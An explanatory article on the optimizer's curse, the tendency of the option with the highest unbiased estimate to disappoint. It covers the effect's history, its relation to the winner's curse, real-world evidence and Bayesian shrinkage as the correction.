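# The Optimizer's Curse: Smith and Winkler on Why Chosen Options Disappoint and How to Correct the Estimates

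## What is postdecision surprise, and how did it become the optimizer's curse?

The optimizer's curse is a statistical effect in decision making. A person who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate gets, on average, less than that estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased on its own. James E. Smith and Robert L. Winkler of Duke University's business school named the effect in 2006, writing for decision analysts, who rank options by a numerical estimate such as expected profit. The idea goes back at least to a two-page finance note of 1974, and organization theorists wrote about something very close to it in 1984 under the name postdecision surprise.

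### The executive and her analysts

Smith and Winkler (2006) open *The optimizer's curse* with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected net present value, meaning the value today of the money it should bring in, less the costs. She is inclined to agree, but she remembers that earlier recommendations of this kind fell short. She can find nothing unfair in the analysis but still feels sceptical, and Smith and Winkler think she has good reason to be.

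Suppose the analysts estimated the value of ten investments, and their highest estimate was $12 million. We write V_i for the estimated value of option i, and i* for the option with the highest estimate, so V_{i*} is $12 million. The true value, μ_i, is the expected value the analysts would have reached with unlimited time, money and computing power. If their estimates typically miss the true value by about $4 million in either direction, the standard deviation of the error, σ, is about $4 million.

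The estimates are conditionally unbiased if these misses average out to zero whatever the true values are. In symbols, E[V_i | μ_1, …, μ_n] = μ_i for every option. Before she opened the report, the executive also knew something about investments of this sort, perhaps that they are worth about $5 million on average, give or take a few million. That distribution of likely true values is her prior. When she combines it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, the resulting expected true value of an option is its posterior mean. For the recommended investment, it would normally fall between $5 million and $12 million.

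She will probably never learn the true value of what she chose. She sees only the realized value, x, which is the money the investment makes, and even a good investment can lose money. Smith and Winkler treat x as a random draw from a distribution whose mean is the true value. The postdecision surprise is x_i* − V_i*, the realized value of the chosen option minus its estimate. She feels some elation if the surprise is positive and disappointment if it is negative. Over many decisions the luck in x averages out, so the average surprise tends toward the average of μ_i* − V_i*, the true value minus the estimate.

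If the executive drew her investments out of a hat, that average would be zero, because each estimate is unbiased. She takes the top of the list instead, and the top of the list is where the overestimates collect. So the average surprise is negative. Turned around, as V_i* − μ_i*, it is the expected disappointment, and a positive expected disappointment that comes from this kind of selection is the optimizer's curse. (Terms vary. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, calls the same gap "regret", a word that decision theorists more often use for the loss from not having picked the best option.)

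### Is there such a thing as the true value?

Everything above depends on the true value, which nobody has in practice. In the pages of the 2006 paper that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler acknowledge that it is an idealization. They write that the estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting study, whereas calculating the true value might cost millions. The "error" in an estimate is therefore the difference between the results of a cheap analysis and a complete one. This differs from the gap between a forecast and the later outcome, which also includes luck.

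Smith and Winkler note in their first footnote that decision analysts had argued about the word "true" for decades. Their usage follows Matheson, who in 1968 wrote of the probabilities or values "given by a complete analysis". Tani objected in 1978 that such a value is subjective, since it depends on what the decision maker knows, and he preferred to speak of "authentic" probabilities. Smith and Winkler acknowledge the concern but keep "true", which they call natural and standard in this setting, citing its use by Dennis Lindley and others.

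Tani seems right about the philosophy, but the argument for the curse still holds. It requires only a fixed quantity that the estimates measure with error, and the result of a complete analysis can be that quantity even if it is specific to one decision maker. His objection matters more for how people talk about the curse. Two executives with different information could each commission a perfect analysis of the same investment and get different true values, so an estimate can be unbiased for one and biased for the other.

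### Brown, and Harrison and March

The earliest clear statement in this line of research comes from corporate finance. Brown (1974), in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates*, examined the revenues a firm projects for the capital projects it considers. The economist Richard Thaler summarized the point in *The Winner's Curse* (1988), part of a column on anomalies in economic behaviour. If a firm considers many projects and selects only a few, the actual net revenues of the selected projects will tend to be lower than projected, even if the projections are unbiased for the complete set.

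Brown's title calls the bias "apparent" because it can arise even when the forecasters are unbiased. Someone who checks the firm's finished projects against their forecasts sees only projects that the firm adopted because their forecasts were high. That person will find the forecasts too high and suspect the forecasters. Other writers on corporate finance pursued the point over the next decade or so. One of them, Miller, argued that managers should apply a deliberate conservative bias in capital budgeting, which is a rough version of the remedy that Smith and Winkler later worked out by Bayesian methods.

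Ten years after Brown, Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision making and postdecision surprises*, brought the question to students of organizations. (The Harrison in question is almost certainly J. Richard Harrison, whose other work deals with boards of directors and organizational culture. The reference list of *The Optimizer's Curse* has "Harrison J. R.", Thaler has the same initials, and Exaly, a site that compiles publication lists, puts the paper under J. Richard Harrison. The library catalogue EconBiz credits it to J. Michael Harrison, who wrote on martingales and continuous trading.)

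By Thaler's account, Harrison and March showed that decision makers will systematically see outcomes worse than they expected in any decision with great uncertainty, many alternatives or both. The disappointment comes from gathering estimates and acting on the best of them, which is an intelligent way to decide. It requires at least some uncertainty and more than one option, because there is no expected disappointment when the estimates are perfect or when the only option has an unbiased estimate.

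Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it will hire, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations. A run of disappointing hires is therefore weak evidence that a department hires badly, since it may just be interviewing many candidates. This assumes that the department takes its own ratings at face value. A committee that had learned to lower its expectations of its favourite would hire the same person and be less disappointed.

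Thaler uses "postdecision surprise" only for outcomes that are worse than expected. Smith and Winkler, who credit the idea to Harrison and March, allow the surprise to be positive or negative, then show that it is negative on average.

### The name, and a second discovery

Brown had already identified the effect, and Harrison and March had written about postdecision surprise, before Smith and Winkler published their paper in 2006. Smith and Winkler gave a general proof, worked out how large the disappointment can be, and proposed correcting the estimates with a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". They also gave the effect a memorable name, the optimizer's curse. They thought the decision analysis and management science communities did not understand or appreciate the effect well, and suggested that it might explain some of decision makers' scepticism about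 analysts' results. If so, these decision makers had noticed a real problem with the recommendations but lacked an explanation for it.

One table of simulated results in the paper was wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the problem, and in a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to an error in their simulation. The corrected disappointments are substantially larger and shrink more slowly as the options' true values move apart. This strengthens their case, but anyone who copies the original table will understate the effect.

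The name spread well beyond decision analysis. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, retold the executive's story for a general online readership and quoted a passage on the curse from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In the drug industry, where companies must choose which compounds to take into expensive late trials, the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive has called the 2006 paper "famous".

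Rogard, Gelman and Lu reached the same idea independently. They submitted *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (2007) to a statistics journal in October 2003, more than two years before Smith and Winkler's paper came out. In their example, one method of teaching mathematics works better in some school districts and a second works better in the others. A planner wants to use the better method in each district and, before paying for a national study, wants to know what average test score that policy would produce.

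Rogard and colleagues show that the natural estimate is too high. The planner tests a few pupils under each method in each district, takes the higher of the two averages as the district's score, and averages these scores over the country. Each district average is unbiased, but the higher of the two is a biased estimate of the higher true mean, because the planner tends to pick whichever average noise has raised. Averaging over many districts doesn't remove the bias, because the errors in the chosen averages tend to be upward. The overestimate grows with the noise in the test scores and shrinks where one method is clearly better.

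Rogard and colleagues' bias compares the highest estimate with the value of the truly best option, whereas Smith and Winkler's expected disappointment compares it with the value of the option the decision maker picked. The picked option can't be better than the best one, so expected disappointment is at least as large as the bias. The difference between the two is what the decision maker loses by sometimes picking the wrong option.

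In a July 2026 blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman compared the two papers. He wrote that Smith and Winkler's is better "for sure", and not only in its title, because they make a much stronger case that the problem matters. His own group's paper had three citations after about twenty years, which he partly blamed on its "dry-as-dust" title. He also thought each paper had a good deal that the other lacked. Smith and Winkler treat one choice among many options that may differ in how uncertain they are, while his group treated many choices between two options, and he sees both as cases of a single principle.

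Gelman adds a clarification that is easy to miss. In his setting the curse does not mean that the optimizer is deciding badly. Picking the higher estimate can be the best that anyone could do with the information, and the mistake lies in believing the number attached to it. (Where some estimates are much noisier than others, the choice itself can go wrong too, which is part of the case for a Bayesian correction.)

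### Rival bidders and optimistic forecasters

The optimizer's curse is closely related to the winner's curse, and people often confuse the two. Thaler traces the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. It can arise when several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each has an unbiased estimate from its own experts. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be the company whose experts overestimated the tract's value the most. It may then pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected. Thaler likens the second, milder outcome to postdecision surprise.

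Thaler describes an experiment that shows how strong the auction effect can be. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Winners overpaid by about $2 on average because the auction selected the few students who had guessed high.

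In both cases someone acts on the largest of several noisy estimates, and Gelman agreed with a reader that the mathematical structure is similar. But in the auction many parties estimate the value of the same thing and competition selects the highest estimate, whereas the executive herself chooses among one team's estimates of many things. Without rival bidders, a company with an unbiased estimate of its tract would have no reason to expect disappointment. The executive does have reason to expect it, even though she has no rivals.

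The bidder also has a harder problem than the executive, who can read the whole list of estimates. The bidder sees only its own estimate and has to work out what winning would imply about everyone else's. As Thaler notes, when there are more competitors, a company must bid higher to win, but it is also more likely to have overestimated if it does win. More competitors therefore give it reasons both to raise its bid and to lower it.

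Biased forecasting is also distinct from the curse, but in practice it is the hardest explanation to tell apart from it. Thaler reports a study by Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico, issued between 1954 and 1969, on which the companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease in present value. (Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, using other assumptions, calculated that the companies made money, though 12 of the 18 busiest bidders would have made more by bidding less.) Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen attributed the poor returns from the earliest sales to "excessive enthusiasm" about how much oil there was, which is an explanation by bias. Thaler finds the same returns consistent with the winner's curse, so disappointing returns alone cannot show which explanation is right.

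Pharmaceutical Executive uses archery to distinguish bias from imprecision. Bias is like misaligned sights that send every arrow to the right of the target, while imprecision is like an unsteady hand that scatters arrows around the bullseye. Imprecision alone is enough to cause the optimizer's curse. INFORMS's announcement of a 2021 talk on project selection, *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, warns that executives may accuse their project evaluators of optimism even when the evaluations are unbiased.

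The rejected projects would show whether the analyst inflates every estimate or the disappointment comes from selection alone. An analyst who inflates everything will have overestimated the rejected projects too. If the estimates are unbiased, the errors average zero over the full list, so when the chosen project's estimate is too high on average, the estimates of the rejected ones must be too low on average. But a company doesn't build the projects it rejects, so it never learns their actual values. The nearest substitute is to pay a second team, which hasn't seen the original figures, to estimate some of the rejected projects.

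## Why does picking the highest unbiased estimate disappoint, and by how much?

The proof that selection alone causes disappointment is short, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors or their independence. Let j be the option that is truly best, so that no true value is higher than μ_j. The decision maker doesn't know which option that is and picks i*, the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim writes the core of the proof in one line:

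V_i* − μ_i* ≥ V_i* − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j

The expression on the left is the disappointment with the chosen option. Replacing μ_i* with μ_j cannot increase it, because μ_j is the highest true value. Replacing V_i* with V_j cannot increase it either, because V_i* is the highest estimate. The result, V_j − μ_j, is the error in the estimate of the truly best option, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment is always at least as large as this error, so its average cannot be negative.

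The true values alone determine which option is j, so its estimate is unbiased, just as it would be for any option named in advance. But the errors help determine which option is i*, so V_i* − μ_i* need not average zero.

The proof leaves open when the average is exactly zero. Adding back what each replacement removed gives

E[V_i* − μ_i*] = E[V_i* − V_j] + E[μ_j − μ_i*]

Here E[V_i* − V_j] is the average amount by which the top estimate exceeds the best option's estimate, and E[μ_j − μ_i*] is the average true value lost by picking the wrong option. Neither can be negative, so the expected disappointment is zero only if both are zero. For that, the decision maker must always pick a truly best option, and no other option's estimate may ever exceed the best option's. This happens if the estimates are perfect, if the options are too far apart for any possible error to reorder them, or if every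 estimate is wrong by the same amount. With independent normal errors it never quite happens, because a normal error can be arbitrarily large.

A form of the same bias arises when researchers optimize decisions from data. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) consider someone who picks the decision with the lowest average cost in a sample and then reports that average as the expected cost. They derive the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum is no higher than the minimum of the averages. They also relate it to overfitting in machine learning, where a model performs better on its training data than on new data.

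### The number of options

In the pages that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler start with options that all have the same true value and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The expected disappointment is then the expected value of the largest of n errors. For two options it is about 0.56σ, because the higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two errors is zero in expectation, and their expected gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.

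The expected disappointment rises to 0.85σ with three options, 1.03σ with four, 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten. The executive had ten investments and a σ of about $4 million, so 1.54σ is about $6.2 million. If her investments were really worth the same, she should expect the winner to fall short of its $12 million estimate by about half.

The expected disappointment grows more slowly as options are added, for two reasons. When the true values are equal, the second option has a one-in-two chance of getting the highest estimate, but the tenth has only a one-in-ten chance. And when a later option does get the highest estimate, it usually beats the previous maximum by little, because large normal errors are rare. About one in 44 lies more than 2σ above the mean, and about one in 740 lies more than 3σ above. In the textbook passage reproduced in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*,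 Russell and Norvig give an expected disappointment of about 2σ for 30 options. For a thousand options, it would still be only about 3.2σ.

However, the disappointment is proportional to σ, so halving the errors would halve it. Asking for five proposals instead of ten would reduce it by only a quarter, and the executive might never see the best proposal.

### Options that differ, and the corrected figures

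Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst case, in a sense, because even a decision maker with perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. They then consider three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with independent, normal errors that have a standard deviation of one. As Δ grows, the decision maker picks the best option more often and the expected disappointment falls.

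In the printed paper, the expected disappointment falls much too fast. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction lists the correct figures beside the wrong ones. Some of these figures are below, in units of σ.

| Separation Δ | Disappointment as printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% |
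| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If Δ = 1 and σ is $4 million, the three investments could truly be worth $1 million, $5 million and $9 million. The executive picks the best one 73% of the time, but her expected disappointment is still 0.54σ, or about $2.2 million. The printed figure would give $0.9 million. Picking the best investment doesn't protect her from disappointment, because when the options are close, the one with the highest estimate has probably been helped by an upward error.

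The simulation behind the wrong figures probably compared the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the true value of the chosen one. Smith and Winkler do not describe the error, but the arithmetic supports this explanation. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the middle option about 22% of the time, losing 1, and the worst option about 5% of the time, losing 2, for an average loss of about 0.32. Subtracting this from the correct disappointment of 0.54 gives the printed figure of 0.22, and the same calculation comes within about 0.02 of the other printed figures. If this explanation is right, the printed column correctly reports a different quantity, the bias that Rogard, Gelman and Lu studied.

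On this reading, the gap between the two columns is the average loss from picking the wrong option. It is zero when the options are equal, peaks at about a third of σ when Δ is around 0.8, and then shrinks as mistakes become rare. The options that cause the most disappointment are therefore not the ones with the largest average loss.

The wrong figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's lecture notes of December 2019. A student who relied on them would conclude that the curse nearly vanishes at Δ = 2, where the corrected figure for the disappointment is still a fifth of σ.

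### Errors that the options share

All of these figures assume that the errors are independent, but estimates for different options often share inputs. In Smith and Winkler's examples, several strategies for one research project all depend on the same probability of technical success, and several ways of developing one oil field all depend on the same estimate of the oil in place. If the shared input is too high, every option looks too good.

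Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two options of equal true value. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount c. If the errors are independent, both estimates are too low a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, at least one is too high, and the decision maker picks an option whose estimate is too high. The expected disappointment is ¾c − ¼c, or c/2.

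If the errors are perfectly positively correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and both are too low the other half. Picking the higher estimate therefore doesn't favor positive errors, and the expected disappointment is zero. If the errors are perfectly negatively correlated, one estimate is always too high, the decision maker always picks it, and the expected disappointment is c. For any correlation ρ in between, the expected disappointment is c(1 − ρ)/2.

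When errors are normal, a moderate positive correlation between them leaves most of the disappointment in place. If each error has standard deviation σ and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, only the part of the error specific to each option can affect the ranking, and that part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). For ten options with equal true values, a correlation of 0.5 would therefore lower the expected disappointment from 1.54σ to 1.09σ.

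A shared error also remains in the estimate of whichever option wins. An oil company that has misjudged the size of its field may be badly wrong about the value of the chosen plan, but it is as likely to be pleasantly surprised as disappointed. Correlation between the true values, by contrast, increases the disappointment, as *The optimizer's curse* also notes, because true values that move together tend to be closer to each other.

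### The value that an analysis claims to add

To show that their work is worth its cost, analysts naturally take the estimated value of the option they recommend and subtract that of the default, meaning what the company would have done without an analysis. *The optimizer's curse* calls this difference the "value added" and applies the curse to it.

The claimed value added is V_i* − V_d, where d is the default, and the true value added is μ_i* − μ_d. The company chose the default before anyone saw the estimates, so the error in V_d averages zero, while the error in V_i* averages the expected disappointment. The claimed value added therefore exceeds the true value added by the expected disappointment, on average. If the default is one of the options in the analysis, the claimed value added can never be negative, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the default's.

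Suppose the executive's default was one of her ten investments and all ten were worth the same. On average, her analysts would claim to have added $6.2 million when they had added nothing. Now suppose the default is the $9 million investment in the earlier example, where the three investments are worth $1 million, $5 million and $9 million. The analysis can then only do harm, because no other option is worth more. By the figures above, it costs the company about $1.3 million on average, while the analysts claim an average gain of about $0.9 million.

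In *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, which Smith and Winkler cite, Clemen and Kwit (2001) estimated from the company's records that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the period. If that total rests on the analysts' own estimates of the options they recommended, the curse has inflated it. The excess could be small or large, depending on the size of the errors and how close the competing strategies were.

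Adding up many projects doesn't remove the bias, any more than averaging over many school districts did for Rogard and colleagues, so a company could arrive at a total that is stable and too high. (Clemen and Kwit also credit decision analysis with benefits that the curse leaves alone, such as more careful thinking about alternatives and a better understanding of risk.)

### Evidence from real decisions

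Smith and Winkler thought the curse is common in practice but may be hard to demonstrate with actual data, according to a summary of *The optimizer's curse*. The difficulty arises because a company sees only realized values, which include luck. Suppose the expected disappointment is $2 million, and the gap between outcome and estimate varies across decisions with a standard deviation of $20 million. A company would need about 400 comparable decisions before the average shortfall was two standard errors from zero. Few companies have such records, and Clemen and Kwit remark that decision-analysis projects are typically one-off, which makes even their value hard to document. A company that did find a shortfall would still have to rule out optimism in the original estimates as the cause.

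Transport infrastructure projects tend to cost more than forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues have argued that this pattern must come from deliberate misrepresentation by promoters, because honest mistakes would scatter more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that this does not follow. They apply essentially Brown's argument to planners who prefer projects with low forecast costs and high forecast benefits.

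Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how large the effect could be, using the 461 road and rail investments considered for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average, and their forecast benefits were about 15% too high. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%.

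Tougher competition among projects increased the disappointment. In another run, they copied the list ten times over to get 4,610 candidates, set the errors at 40% and selected a tenth of the projects. Costs were almost 40% above forecast, and forecast benefits were almost 30% too high. For comparison, a review of 21 studies of real projects found average cost overruns of between 0% and 50%.

The Swedish projects are real but the errors are simulated, so the exercise shows only that selection could produce overruns of the usual size. Eliasson and Fosgerau write that they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deception. The mechanism also requires forecasts to influence which projects go ahead, and some studies of Swedish and Norwegian planning found little sign that benefit-cost ratios did. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer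 that forecast costs nearly always matter by themselves, because money is scarce. On the other hand, the listed costs and benefits must themselves contain errors, which probably make the projects look more different from one another than they are. That would make the simulation understate the bias.

They also found that a government that reacts to overruns by demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio will increase the average overestimate, because a project then needs a larger upward error to be approved. The forecasts are still worth using, because even with very noisy estimates, the selected projects had a much higher true benefit-cost ratio on average than projects picked at random.

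*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) uses the auction term for the optimizer's curse and examines decisions made for many people at once with a statistical model. It reviews a decade of papers in Management Science, the journal that published Smith and Winkler, and identifies 55 that fitted a model to data, used it to choose a better policy and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers calculated the improvement with the same kind of model they had used to choose the policy, and in 35 of those they used the very same model. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the gain.

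Bastani and colleagues then tested the practice on refugee resettlement, where two research groups had estimated that matching refugees to cities by algorithm would raise employment by 22% to 75%. They built a simulated population that closely resembled one group's American data, but set the refugees' chances of finding work so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated a gain of around 60%, even though the true gain was zero.

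This differs slightly from Smith and Winkler's curse because the models' estimates are biased for some refugees and cities. Because of that bias, choosing the policy with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other can fail as a safeguard, as Bastani and colleagues show for models that statisticians deliberately simplify to keep them stable. The safeguard would work if the estimates were unbiased, since the second half's errors would have played no part in the choice.

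In their example, nearly all past refugees went to city B, and some trait helps people find work equally in either city. It is hard to tell from the data whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B, so the model attributes part of the effect to each explanation. It then recommends B for people with a lot of the trait and A for people with little, and predicts a gain from sorting them this way. A second model, trained on the other half of the data, makes the same error, so it appears to confirm a gain that doesn't exist.

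The simulation shows that the method would have produced estimated gains of that size even if there were none, though this doesn't prove that the published gains are false. Another method avoids the problem by using data only on past refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, giving more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. It requires knowing how likely each placement was, and its estimates can be very noisy, but it doesn't rely on a model to predict what would have happened elsewhere. After seeing the critique, one of the two groups, Bansak and colleagues, has begun to re-estimate its gains without such a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising.

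## How does Bayesian shrinkage remove the expected disappointment?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the analysts' figures as evidence about the options' true values, not as the values themselves. In the passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, the decision maker first states a prior for the true values and describes the accuracy of the estimates by giving their distribution for any given true values. When the estimates arrive, she uses Bayes' rule to compute each option's posterior mean. She then picks the option with the highest posterior mean and uses that mean as her forecast.

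### Why the corrected forecast is right on average

Write V for the whole list of estimates, M_i for the posterior mean of option i, and k for the option with the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 blog post, gives the proof in full, and it takes only a few lines. Once the executive has the estimates in front of her, the posterior means are fixed numbers, so her choice of k is fixed too. The only thing still uncertain is the true value of k, and its expected value given the estimates is M_k by definition:

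E[M_k − μ_k | V] = M_k − E[μ_k | V] = 0

The expected disappointment is zero for every list of estimates she might receive, so it is also zero on average over all of them.

The original estimates fail this test even though they are unbiased given the true values. The posterior means are unbiased given the estimates. Smith and Winkler call this a question of "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When the executive decides, she knows the estimates but not the true values, so the second kind of unbiasedness protects her from expected disappointment. She gives up the first kind, so the posterior mean will be too low on average for a truly excellent investment and too high for a truly poor one.

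Picking the highest of the corrected estimates doesn't bring the problem back, because M_k already accounts for the entire list, including the fact that k ranked highest. Another reader of the same article objected that it should, since the correction only produces a new set of estimates. Shrinking the estimates again would make the forecast too low.

The procedure also leads to better choices, which Smith and Winkler do not explicitly address, according to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*. The posterior mean of the option with the highest raw estimate can never exceed M_k, the highest posterior mean. Someone who picks by posterior means therefore does at least as well on average as someone who picks by raw estimates, and does better if the two methods ever pick options with different posterior means.

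### The normal formula

The arithmetic is simplest when the true values are independent draws from a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ_i. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

M_i = α_i V_i + (1 − α_i) m, where α_i = τ²/(τ² + σ_i²)

The shrinkage weight α_i is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between options. If the errors are small compared with those differences, α_i is close to one and shrinkage hardly changes the estimate. If the errors are much larger, α_i is close to zero and the executive should mostly ignore the analysis.

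Her analysts' errors have a standard deviation of $4 million. If her prior for investments of this sort has a mean of $5 million and a standard deviation of $3 million, then α is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. The $12 million estimate shrinks to 0.36 × 12 + 0.64 × 5, or about $7.5 million.

In an invented case, the analysts are surer of some estimates than of others. The prior's mean and standard deviation are both $10 million.

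| Option | Estimate ($ million) | Error standard deviation | Shrinkage weight | Posterior mean ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 20.0 |
| C | 24 | 5 | 0.8 | 21.2 |

The correction reverses the ranking. Option A looked best by a wide margin, but most of its lead came from an analysis that can easily be wrong by $20 million. It would have needed an estimate of $66 million to match C after the correction. An executive who took the original estimates at face value would pick A, expect $40 million and get $16 million on average. With the correction, she would pick C, expect $21.2 million and get that amount on average.

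C's lead over B is small, though. The posterior standard deviations are about $7.1 million for B and $4.5 million for C, so the probability that C is truly better is only about 56%. After shrinkage, C is her best choice on the evidence, but she may still want to look more closely at B before she commits.

If all three errors had a standard deviation of 10, every weight would be 0.5 and the posterior means would be 25, 20 and 17. The forecast for A would fall from $40 million to $25 million, but A would remain the choice. The ranking stays the same whenever the options share a prior and an error standard deviation, because the formula then moves every estimate the same proportion of the way toward the prior mean. The correction can still change the decision if there is an alternative outside the list. For example, a company that could earn a guaranteed $30 million elsewhere should turn A down.

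### Why nobody has to count the options

The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, n, and the formula corrects for this even though it does not include n. With more options, the highest estimate tends to lie further above the prior mean, and the formula subtracts a fixed proportion of that distance. With three investments, the executive's highest estimate would average about $9.2 million, and the correction would remove exactly the expected disappointment, about $2.7 million. With ten, the two figures would be about $12.7 million and $4.9 million.

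Many statisticians find this hard to accept, because classical methods require an explicit adjustment for having picked the winner. Philip Dawid drew attention to the disagreement in 1994, and Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, illustrated it with a simulation of drug screening. Each of 1,000 simulated experiments measured ten drugs, with an error variance four times the variance of the drugs' true effects, so that α was 0.2. Senn picked one drug at random in half of the experiments and the drug with the highest measurement in the other half. He then fitted a line predicting the true effect from the measured one. The slope was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, a difference he attributes to chance. The winners had higher measurements, but a winner and a random drug with the same measurement had the same expected true effect.

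Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, explains the result by asking what it means to have a prior. Someone who can state the full distribution of true effects is in the position of having already seen thousands of drugs, each measured with an enormous sample. Next to that, the other nine drugs in today's experiment have nothing to add. (They do have something to add if the decision maker is unsure of the prior itself, which is the usual situation in practice.)

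Senn also gives a case in which the selection does matter. Suppose a researcher takes 200 measurements of one drug, splits them at random into ten groups of 20, and reports only the highest group average. All ten averages estimate the same drug's effect, so the nine unreported ones are also evidence about it. A Bayesian who knew all ten would use them all, and one who knew only the highest would have to allow for how the researcher chose it. So although the executive can ignore how many different investments are on her list, she has to consider how many times her analysts redid the same calculation before showing her the most attractive version.

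### Thirty charitable interventions

In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman recommends a plain-English explanation by the blogger titotal. It includes a simulation of an evaluator who compares 30 charitable interventions by the lives they save per million dollars. The true effects come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives.

In the simplest version, all the errors have a standard deviation of 50. In the median run, the top estimate is about 50 lives too high, roughly a quarter more than the true figure. The shrinkage weight is 0.8 for every intervention, so the correction does not change which one is chosen. After the correction, the evaluator is as likely to underestimate the winner as to overestimate it.

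In the version with unequal errors, half of the interventions are "grounded", with the same errors as before, and half are "speculative", with errors four times as large. The two groups are equally good on average, but a speculative intervention had the highest raw estimate in 93% of 10,000 runs. In most of those cases, the grounded intervention with the highest estimate would have been the better choice. An evaluator who ignored speculative interventions would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who followed the raw ranking.

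The correction multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative intervention needs an estimate four times as high to match a grounded one. The evaluator then picks a grounded intervention about 90% of the time and chooses correctly between the top-ranked interventions in the two groups about 75% of the time, up from about 30%. This strategy also saves the most lives on average, slightly more than ignoring the speculative group, because occasionally a speculative estimate is high enough to justify funding that intervention.

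The factor of two follows from the formula. The highest of 15 normal draws averages about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. The top estimate in the grounded group therefore averages about 194 lives, against a true value of about 155, while the top estimate in the speculative group averages about 388, against a true value of about 78.

The simulation favors the correction by supplying the exact spread of the true effects and of the errors. It also assumes that both groups have the same spread of true effects, and titotal warns against concluding that grounded interventions are always better. If the speculative group's true effects were also four times as spread out, its weight would be 0.8 as well, and its best candidates would be the right ones to fund much more often.

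Shrinkage also can't recover information lost in a noisy analysis. In a follow-up, titotal compared 30 interventions with errors of 200 lives each to 30 with errors of 50. The winner actually saved 85 lives per million dollars in the first case and 181 in the second. On those figures, an evaluator with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on better research and still save as many lives with the rest as it would have by skipping the research.

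### Regression to the mean

The weighted average above is also the formula for regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to overstate how unusual something is. If someone plots true values against estimates for a large population of investments and fits a straight line, the slope is α. A slope of 0.36 means that an investment whose estimate is $1 million higher is worth only $360,000 more on average.

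Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains why high estimates tend to be too high. An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the error is positive, and a high estimate makes both more likely. Errors average zero over all projects, but they are positive on average among projects with above-average estimates. If an analyst estimated one of these projects again with an independent error, the second estimate would usually be lower than the first but still above the average for all projects.

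Writers often treat regression to the mean as the same thing as the optimizer's curse. The abstract of *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), for example, describes the overestimation of the largest of many estimates as "selection bias, or regression to the mean". When the population of options is known, the two amounts are equal, because the expected disappointment is the average distance by which the top estimate regresses.

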